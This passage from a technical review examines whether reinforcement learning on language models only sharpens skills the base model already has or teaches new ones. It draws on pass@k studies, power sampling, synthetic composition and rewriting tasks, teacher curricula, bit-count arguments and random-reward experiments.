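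A penalty can still help by limiting changes to the shared weights. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) tried one on Qwen2.5-7B, and it raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 72.0% while pass@1 stayed almost the same. The two results conflict, possibly because the penalties differed in strength.

Reinforcement learning can also eliminate correct ways of solving a single problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 68% of the time and by a rare but also correct method 2% of the time, and fails the other 30%. A group of samples contains the common method and some failures, but not the rare method. If the update raises the weight of the common method by a tenth and cuts that of the failures by a tenth, the three weights add up to 1.038. Rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the rare method from 2% to 1.93%.

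The same update can also make the rare method more common. If the common method had worked on only 30% of attempts and the model had failed on 68%, the rare method would have risen to 2.08%. Declines in the rare method therefore tend to occur on problems that the model already solves fairly often. This simple calculation leaves out that, in a language model, the rare method may share steps with the common one and rise with it.

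Plyusov and colleagues derive how often a group of *N* answers produces an update without containing the rare method. If μ is the total pass rate and τ is the share of answers that use the rare method, the probability is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that the rare method is absent, and the other two remove the groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare method, so the risk of an update that misses the rare method is greatest at intermediate sizes. The second column of this table applies the formula to a problem with μ = 50% and τ = 2%. The other columns give average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO with different group sizes.

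| Answers per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 48% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Pass@256 was lowest with eight answers per group, which is also where the example peaks. The match is partly coincidence, because other values of μ and τ would move the peak. But the runs with two and four answers per group more than tripled pass@1 and still had a higher pass@256 than the base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reliability without narrowing the range of problems a model solves.

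As a remedy, Plyusov and colleagues propose shrinking the updates from groups with many correct answers. They multiply each update by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the share of correct answers in the group and γ is usually 0.5. With eight answers per group, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%.

The modification also helped in a maze task where only one sequence of moves counted as correct. Standard GRPO reached a pass@256 of 67% to 77%, depending on group size, and the modified version reached 76% to 97%. Since the mazes had no alternative solutions to lose, the failures at large *k* came from mazes that the model could no longer solve at all, as with the geometry problem.

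### When an answer is within reach

The ideal update can only multiply probabilities that the base model already has, so it cannot add answers to the model's *support*, the set of answers with a probability above zero. This might seem to imply that reinforcement learning teaches something only if the trained model gives an answer outside the base model's support.

Checking whether the base model gives a correct answer nonzero probability doesn't show whether training taught the skill. A language model's last step, the *softmax*, converts the score of each possible token into a probability that is always above zero. The model therefore assigns some probability to every finite text, including a correct proof of any theorem, so this test would count every skill as elicited.

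A model's skill at a problem depends on the combined probability of all the correct answers, so a low probability for any one of them is not a reliable sign that the skill is missing. If a model writes 500-token solutions at about 1 bit per token, each particular solution has a probability of around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, even if the model solves the problem every time.

The sampling method also changes the support. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, and discards the rest. If the right next token is always among those discarded, the model will never write it, however many attempts it gets, whereas it occasionally would without this setting.

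In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a practical replacement called *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They define elicitation as changing the probabilities of accessible behaviours, and *capability creation*, which corresponds roughly to teaching, as making new behaviours accessible.

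Li and Liu base this on an analogy with free energy, which in physics is energy minus temperature times entropy. High reward corresponds to low energy, and the KL penalty takes the place of entropy. The best distribution is then the one derived above.

In this account, training shifts the log-odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by β. A correct answer that is 1,000 times rarer than a wrong one starts 10 bits behind. At β = 0.2 it gains 5 bits and stays rare, but at β = 0.08 it gains 12.5 bits and becomes about six times as common as the wrong one. A test score can therefore jump suddenly because of gradual reweighting, without the model acquiring a new skill.

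Li and Liu apply the same framework to supervised fine-tuning, with demonstrations in place of rewards. They argue that the source of the candidate answers matters more than whether training uses demonstrations or rewards, and they reject the common view that demonstrations lead only to imitation while rewards lead to discovery. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create a capability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only reweight behavior the model already had.

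Behaviours can be sorted into four groups: those the model already shows reliably, those that appear only in repeated sampling, those behind a *barrier* of unlikely intermediate steps, and those with no support at all. Behaviours behind a barrier are the hardest to classify. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A complete proof would appear once in ten billion attempts, so ordinary RLVR would have nothing to reward. A search that checks each step before continuing would need only about 100 single-step attempts, and the model could then train on the finished proof.

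Li and Liu would count this as creation, because the search made the proof reachable. One could also call it elicitation, since the model could already take every step. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure accessible support and that it depends on the budget, so their framework clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

Wu and colleagues define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with up to 8,192 attempts per question in the main comparisons.

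| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

The "invisible leash" in the paper's title is this tendency to stay within what the starting model could already solve. In all of these comparisons, losses outnumbered gains, and the starting model had also solved at least 98% of the questions that the trained model solved.

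Some of the changes are chance. If a model's pass rate on a question is one in 8,192, it will solve the question in about 63% of tests that allow 8,192 attempts, so two identical models would often differ. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so the smallest model's 175 losses against 48 gains are strong evidence of a real loss. The evidence is weak for the last model in the table, because chance could easily explain its 23 losses against 16 gains.

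The starting models in these four comparisons had already learned to reason from earlier training, so the counts describe only the final stage. The counts also depend on how answers are checked. On some logic puzzles, the starting model often gave its answers in the wrong format, so Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and the program that extracted the answers. They suggest that some of the gains that remained after this change may come from following the format more reliably.

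Any such count also depends on how many attempts each model is allowed. With 1,024 attempts, a problem whose pass rate rises from one in a million to 1% will almost certainly count as gained, while a problem that goes from 1% to 60% will count as solved by both the base model and the trained one. The first change is about 13 bits and the second about 6, but neither number is a natural boundary between elicitation and teaching.

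### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, sampling differently from the base model should give the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

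Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it can favour a different answer. Suppose a model has a 44% chance of beginning with step A, which leads to one solution, and a 56% chance of beginning with step B, which leads to two solutions with 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of the first steps favours B, but squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions favours A, because its one solution is more likely than either of B's.

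Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated revision. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to both versions. This method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

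The table gives the percentage of problems solved on one attempt. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 |
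| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 |

Power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 for both models and did better than GRPO on programming. It uses no demonstrations, rewards or answer key. Karan and Du chose a few settings based on their results, but nothing else came from outside the model, so the improvement must be elicitation. Power sampling's pass@*k* on MATH500 also stayed above the base model's until the two met at large *k*.

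However, lowering the temperature alone recovered 54% of GRPO's improvement on MATH500 for the general model and 67% for the mathematics model. Using ordinary sampling as the baseline therefore overstates the benefit of both power sampling and reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 on newer models, using a lower temperature for the base model and allowing longer answers. Across three models, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. It did not consistently improve scores on AIME. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, ordinary sampling scored 10.0%, power sampling 9.6% and the trained model 23.1%.

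The stronger starting point explains only part of the disagreement. Even when improvement is measured from Karan and Du's low-temperature scores, their method recovers 60% to 70% of GRPO's gain. The longer answers probably explain some of the rest, since power sampling raised the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%.

A more basic difference is that power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, whether or not they are correct. If the correct answer has a probability of 10% and the most common wrong answer has 30%, raising both to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 81 times as likely as the correct one. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it can make the correct answer more likely than the wrong one.

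Other work on power sampling fits this explanation. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit of further sharpening depends on how differently the model scores correct and incorrect answers. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the method helps only if the base model is reasonably good at the task. In its experiments, a mild power of 1.5 raised pass@*k*, but stronger sharpening lowered it.

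Zhang and colleagues then looked for the part of the improvement that power sampling had missed. They had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token whenever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90% of the trained model's gain on AIME. With 256 attempts per problem, this method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the trained model's useful choices did not depend on its narrower range of answers.

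Some of the gain came from starting with the word "Alright", which the trained model nearly always did. Forcing the base model to start the same way raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the full improvement. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes at most about 17 bits, and "Alright" contains no mathematics. The exact share of the gain due to this opening is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" instead raised the score to only 11.6%.

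The later replacements contributed more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. Most were ordinary changes of wording that depended on the context. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait", a word the trained model often wrote before checking its work, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. After the same opening, the base model scored 14.7% with its own first choice at the points of disagreement and 18.4% with the trained model's choices. Reinforcement learning had changed which token the model preferred at particular points, and making the base model follow its own preferences more closely could not reproduce that change.

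## Runs in which reinforcement learning solved what the base model could not

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Base models can already solve many of these problems given enough attempts, which leaves little room for training to add newly solved ones. Other researchers chose tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds, and several found that reinforcement learning made the model much better at them.

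### Longer training

An early example is *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model on varied tasks for much longer than usual. On some of these tasks, the starting model failed even with the most attempts they tested, while the trained model succeeded. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training can narrow the range of problems a model solves by favouring answers that already earn rewards, while prolonged training can widen it by encouraging exploration.

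The counts by Wu and colleagues only partly support this idea, because a later version of the ProRL model became unable to solve far more questions than it became able to solve. Long training may have made some new problems solvable, but it did not widen the overall range of problems the model could solve on these tests.

The gains are also hard to trace to their source. Training can only reward successes, so the model must have had some to start from, either on easier problems of the same kind or in attempts too rare for the test to catch. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they don't know exactly what the starting model had learned. Later studies therefore used invented tasks.

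### Composing functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave uninformative names such as "func_16" to 25 simple operations on strings of letters, such as removing the vowels or duplicating every character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct solutions, so it had to memorize what each function does.

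In the second stage, the model had to apply one function to the result of another, with only their names in the prompt. It received a reward if the final string was correct. The test used functions that the model had already learned but that had not appeared in this stage, so it had never earned a reward for combining them.

| Second stage of training | Correct on two functions (%) | Correct on three functions (%) |
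|---|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

Accuracy on four-function problems also rose, from 1% to 15%, although the model had trained only on shorter ones. On five-function problems, a version trained on a mix of one- and two-function problems scored 4 percentage points higher than the starting model with one attempt and about 25 points higher with 1,024.

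Training on pairs of functions can help a model solve longer chains. Suppose a model passes a result from one function to the next correctly 15% of the time. It solves 15% of two-function problems, but only 0.15⁴, or about one in 2,000, of five-function problems. A group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time for the short problems and less than 1% of the time for the long ones. If training on pairs raises the success rate for each step from 15% to 64%, the pass rate on five-function problems rises to 0.64⁴, or 17%, without any reward for solving one. Yuan and colleagues' gains on long chains were smaller than this, but the principle is the same.

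The trained model's lead can widen over one range of *k* and close over a larger one. In the example, it is 17 points with one attempt, 94 with 16, 60 with 1,024 and less than 1 with 10,000. Yuan and colleagues regard the widening gap on hard problems as clear evidence of a new skill, but the experiment shows that the starting model's successes on many of these problems were very rare, not that it could never have solved them.

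The test problems may also be easier than their number of functions suggests. Reversing the order of words, for example, leaves a single-word input unchanged. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the task, drops functions that leave most inputs unchanged or duplicate another function. The original list has two functions that rotate a string and two that repeat it, so some pairs of functions in the test may do the same thing as pairs in training.

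During the second stage, no one showed the model how to combine functions. One pass over the 50,000 problems, with 16 answers each, produces 800,000 scores. These carry at most about 200,000 bits by the tighter limit for problems with one right answer. The model learned what the functions do during the earlier fine-tuning.

It is less clear that the fine-tuned model lacked the skill of combining functions. On three-function problems, more than half of its answers ignored the composition entirely, and more than a third misread its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no answers ignored the composition, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. But the earlier fine-tuning used 116,000 single-function examples, which may have trained the model to answer as if each problem had only one function. Llama had probably trained on many nested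 function calls in ordinary code. If it could already follow them, reinforcement learning may have removed that habit, which would be elicitation.

### Models whose whole training is known

One can rule out such hidden knowledge by training a model from scratch. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with models of 100 million parameters. A program generated school-style word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo, and controlled how many arithmetic operations each one needed. The models were trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

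The experimenters then ran GRPO on problems from several ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they used for training. This is the usual picture of sharpening. On longer problems, the result depended on the training range:

- With 11 to 14 operations, the base model still succeeded occasionally within 128 attempts. Training on these problems raised pass@128 on them.
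- With 15 to 20 operations, the base model's pass@128 was near zero. Training on the 11-to-14 range raised it here too, although the model had earned no rewards on problems this long.

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond what the base model could already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range where training helps the model's "edge of competence", and they use it to reconcile the earlier studies. Yue and colleagues tested subjects that pretraining had covered well, while ProRL and the string experiment used tasks that pretraining had hardly covered.

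Reinforcement learning also depended on the base model having some experience of the setting. In another experiment, the models learned problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but saw only two-operation problems in a second. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on 20-operation problems.

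If the one per cent share refers to tokens, it is about 100 million of them. The rewards carried much less information. GRPO used 200,000 problems, which would give 1.2 million scores at six answers each, the number in the paper's cost formula. Under the tighter limit, those scores carry at most about 560,000 bits. The reward stage used a small amount of outside information to extend skills that had taken a very large amount of text to build.

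The same study compared reinforcement learning with further training on text, using equal compute. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did best when most of the compute went to predicting more worked solutions and only a little to reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, a larger share for reinforcement learning worked better. Adding partial credit for correct intermediate steps to the reward raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5%. This credit supplies extra information from outside the model, because the checker has the correct steps as well as the answer.

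### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, looked for new kinds of steps, since solving a longer problem may only require more of the same steps. They pretrained a small model from scratch on only single applications of string-rewriting rules, such as shrinking "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a particular symbol.

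The model had 256 tokens to write out its steps. Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems did not fit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as shrinking "bae" directly to "a", which combines the two rules above.

Of 16 problems whose step-by-step solution fit, the base model solved 10 within 1,024 attempts. It solved three of 16 that were one step too long and one of 16 that were two steps too long. It solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. Those 32,768 failed attempts put its average pass rate there below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

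The training set contained no problems from the two hardest levels. Of its problems, 60% fit within the limit, and the rest were one or two steps over. Early successes were mostly single rule applications. Valid shortcuts became more common from about the 5,000th iteration and overtook single steps at around the 12,500th. The model then reused these shortcuts on harder problems.

The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so answers with invalid steps could also earn it. Fine-tuning on successful answers taught the model these invalid steps as well as the useful ones, and its progress levelled off early. GRPO also used the failed answers and kept invalid steps rare. This difference may also explain why fine-tuning did so much worse in the string experiment.

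The token limit explains only part of the base model's failure. With more space, it might have written out some of the same reductions step by step, but it also failed on six of the 16 problems that fit within the limit. The shortcuts were new in the sense that no pretraining example contained one as a single step.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found that models developed the shortcuts readily if their pretraining data had often contained several reductions in a row. A control model pretrained on about as many reductions, but less often in sequence, made much less progress, and the scores alone could not make up for this difference.

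A repeat of the main experiment used Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. Meaningless tokens replaced the names of the operations, and the demonstrations taught only single-step simplifications. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

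Qwen also learned a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits, which rules out simple memorization of rewarded strings. But Qwen probably knew the laws of logic from pretraining, and new names may not have fully hidden them. The small model trained from scratch is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure.

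### Studies in which composition did not appear

In other experiments, reinforcement learning did not teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored more than 69% on each one, but almost always failed problems that required two together. This matches the string experiment, in which rewarding models for single functions did not help them solve three-function problems, since a model that never sees a combined problem in training is never rewarded for combining skills.

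Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a closer conflict in *Select and Improve*. They used demonstrations to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic in a system of 11 symbols, then trained it with GRPO on chains of three to five linked problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains when the demonstrations had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when they had included only single problems, even though the model had the separate skills.

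This result may differ from that of Yuan and colleagues because they started with chains of two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three, so a model without the skill had no easier combined problems to practise on. Their task also had only 11 possible symbols, so a random guess was right 9% of the time, and most early rewards may have gone to guesses instead of successful chains. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the models also differed in size, at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

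In a related test, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed the model one or two ways to solve the single problems. Working forwards suits calculations, and working backwards suits problems with an unknown starting number. A model that had seen both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on longer problems, mainly by learning when to use each. A model that had seen only the backward method improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown, but stayed at about 12% on calculations, because rewards improved the method it had but did not lead it to discover the forward method.

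Ma and Anand reached a similar conclusion in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, using programs that transform grids of numbers. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and allowed 64 attempts per problem. A handful of demonstrations that allowed no shortcut were enough to teach composition, while ten times as many that did allow shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning maintained the skill but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

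In the successful runs, the model could usually earn some rewards on an easier version of the task, and what it learned there also helped with the harder version. Without such a stepping stone, training has nothing to reinforce. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the model more ways to reach a reward by encouraging variety. It scores a set of answers by multiplying their average reward by the diversity of their strategies, so a failed answer can receive a positive signal for trying something different. But if every answer in the set fails, the product is still zero, so the method needs at least one success to work.

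### Hints from a teacher

When a model has no successes to build on, a teacher can supply some. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they first sampled up to 256 answers per training problem, with three random seeds, to find the problems near the limit of what the model could solve. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

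The table compares pass@256 for the base model, ordinary RLVR and this curriculum.

| Model | AIME 2024: base | AIME 2024: RLVR | AIME 2024: curriculum | MATH500: base | MATH500: RLVR | MATH500: curriculum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
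| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 |

Averaged over these tests and AIME 2025, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also found that, across the five comparisons, 226 of the 538 problems the base models had left unsolved became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved afterwards, 38 that the base models had solved must have been lost. The ratio of problems gained to lost is much better than the ProRL model's, though on different tests and with far fewer attempts.

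Some of the paper's figures appear inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. Across all five models, the percentages imply that unsolved problems fell from about 544 to 371, so the overall improvement does not depend on that discrepancy. The paper also gives two pass@1 scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

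Some of the base scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing with 256 tries per problem would solve about 23% of AIME on average, but the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on long reasoning, scored only 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 10.0% on AIME 2025. Many of its answers may have hit a length limit before giving a result, in which case part of the gain would come from learning to finish within the limit. The gains for the two Qwen2.5 models are easier to interpret, but on AIME 2024 each is only about four problems out of 30.

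### Separating the teacher's bits from the rewards

The curriculum's gains depended on both rewards and tokens from a teacher. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received 103 worked solutions and Llama received 60. If the solutions averaged 1,000 tokens, they supplied roughly 100,000 bits to Qwen and 60,000 to Llama, at the usual rate of 1 bit per token.

Finding the right problems took a lot of computing power but supplied little information. Sampling from the 1,948 training problems could produce up to 1.5 million answers per round, but sorting the problems into five levels of difficulty supplies at most 2.3 bits per problem, or about 4,500 bits per round.

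After training on solutions to 60 other problems, Llama solved 90 test problems that it had failed before, so the teacher's solutions cannot simply have listed the test answers. The solutions also had to follow a template that included a check halfway through, a look at another method and a final review. Learning to work in this way may have brought out mathematics that the models could already do. The solutions could equally have taught new methods, since 60,000 bits are more than enough to describe them.

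Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum only with the base model and ordinary RLVR. Separating the effects of the teacher, the rewards and the selection of problems would also require a run with the teacher's solutions but no rewards, and another with the same problems but no teacher. Wu and colleagues' results with demonstrations alone suggest that the teacher could account for much of the rise in pass@256, and that the rewards may mainly have made the new successes more reliable.

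The string and word-problem experiments, by contrast, added no new demonstrations during reinforcement learning. The gains in that stage came from rewards and the model's own practice. Demonstrations and pretraining had supplied the separate skills earlier, so the source of the bits depends on which model counts as the base. The string experiment used more than 100,000 demonstrations if the base is the original Llama, but only scores if it is the fine-tuned Llama.

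### Whether a combination counts as a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a novel strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities, and they cite research suggesting that people learn many skills this way. Li and Liu would also say that training had created a skill if the base model could not reach the combination within a realistic budget. A stricter standard that did not count such combinations as new skills would exclude too much. Every computer program combines a few kinds of instruction, but knowing the instructions does not make someone able to write every program.

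The argument for no is that combining skills can take very little information once a model has them. With 25 functions, there are more than nine million possible chains of five. The scores in the string experiment could not have supplied the results for all of them, so the model must have worked out the answers from functions it knew. Beyond those functions, it needed only one short rule: start with the innermost function and pass each result outwards. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly distinguishes the separate skills from the "routers" that connect them. A model that has learned from large amounts of code may already have had this rule, in which case training only had to get the model to use it.

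Another result from the string experiment fits both answers. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with the basic arithmetic skills solved 17% of the three-number problems. Rewards for single string functions raised this to about 20%, and rewards that included combined functions raised it to 35%, though the model had received no rewards for Countdown. It may have learned a general skill of composition, or the rewards may have elicited a general habit of working through every part of a problem. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so the string training did not help without them.

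Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse composition with handling longer problems. The word problems that Zhang, Neubig and Yue studied are open to this objection, because pretraining already included chains of up to ten operations. The rewriting shortcuts are less open to it, because they replaced several steps with one that never appeared in pretraining. These shortcuts come closest to teaching by rewards alone, while the string experiment could be either teaching or elicitation.

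For someone assessing a dangerous skill, whether training would elicit or teach it may matter less than how much training it would take. If a model has all the parts of the skill and a checker can score simple combinations of them, an attacker may be able to train the full skill without any demonstration of it. A test showing that the model has only the parts, with a pass@1024 of zero on the full skill, would therefore not be reassuring.

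### What small models can show

The clearest experiments used the smallest models. The word-problem models had 100 million parameters and the rewriting model had roughly 40 million, while most of the others had between 1.5 and 8 billion. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that invented tasks may not capture the complexity of real reasoning, where skills are harder to separate.

Reinforcement learning could teach larger models more new procedures than it teaches small ones, or fewer. Larger models have more separate skills, which gives reinforcement learning more to combine and makes early successes more likely. But their pretraining also included more combinations of skills, so a procedure that a small model has to learn may only need eliciting in a large one. The experiments with tiny adapters suggest this for school mathematics, where larger models needed smaller changes to their weights.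 They provide little evidence about problems at the limit of what the larger models can do.

Small experiments also tend to have short training runs. Cai and colleagues used fewer than 2,000 problems, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on millions of scored answers. A long run gives the model more time to turn a rare success into a common one and then build on it, but also more time to lose other solutions. Finding out which effect is larger at scale would require sampling the large model's base version many times on the same problems and knowing what its pretraining contained, which developers rarely disclose.

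## What a bit count can and cannot prove

A common argument uses the small size of the reward signal to show that reinforcement learning cannot teach:

1. The scores in a training run carry few bits.
2. A new skill takes many bits.
3. Reinforcement learning can therefore only elicit skills that the model already has.

At one bit per episode at most, the mathematics run at Thinking Machines could supply up to 320,000 bits and the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run about 5 million. Those numbers are small compared with billions of weights, but we can conclude that a run supplied too few bits to teach a skill only if specifying the skill takes more bits than that. A general rule may take very few, though a long list of facts takes many. The conclusion also holds only if a model cannot work out a skill for itself.

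Another version of the argument starts from pass rates. If the base model almost never solves a problem, nearly every score is a failure and provides almost no information, so training cannot start. Anything that reinforcement learning improves must therefore have had a reasonable pass rate beforehand, which suggests that the model already had the skill.

This is right about a single problem, but a model can start with easier problems than the ones it eventually solves. In the string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, shortcuts that the model learned on easier problems also solved problems that the base model had never solved. In self-play, a program plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and it keeps winning about half the time however strong it becomes. A workable pass rate at every stage of training therefore does not show that the model had the final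 skill at the start.

### When training supplies too little

A bit count can prove elicitation if the skill consists of facts that the model could not work out. If the skill needs *K* bits of such facts and training supplied at most *S*, then at least *K* − *S* bits were in the model beforehand. Suppose a model receives 1,000 pass/fail scores, which supply at most 1,000 bits, and can then translate 4,096 French words. If each translation is worth 12 bits, the total is 49,152 bits, so the model must already have had at least 48,152 of them.

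This reasoning works for any training algorithm, even if we don't know what was in the pretraining data. But it requires counting all the information that came from outside the model, including facts in the problem texts and the experimenter's choices between runs.

In the extreme case, *S* is zero because the rewards are unrelated to the right answers. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit but shares no information with an answer key. If a model gets better at mathematics after training on coin-toss rewards, the improvement cannot have come from information in the rewards.

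### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---:|
| Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Those that matched the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
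| Those that matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Those with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Even a reward probability of one in a thousand eventually improved the model. A probability of zero left it unchanged, because GRPO then had no differences in reward to compare.

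Part of the explanation is that the model already tended to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it only 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

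Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%. Choosing between code and words takes one bit, and the choice helps only a model that is good at predicting what code will print.

Random rewards seldom helped other model families. OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random ones. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

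### How coin tosses can change a model

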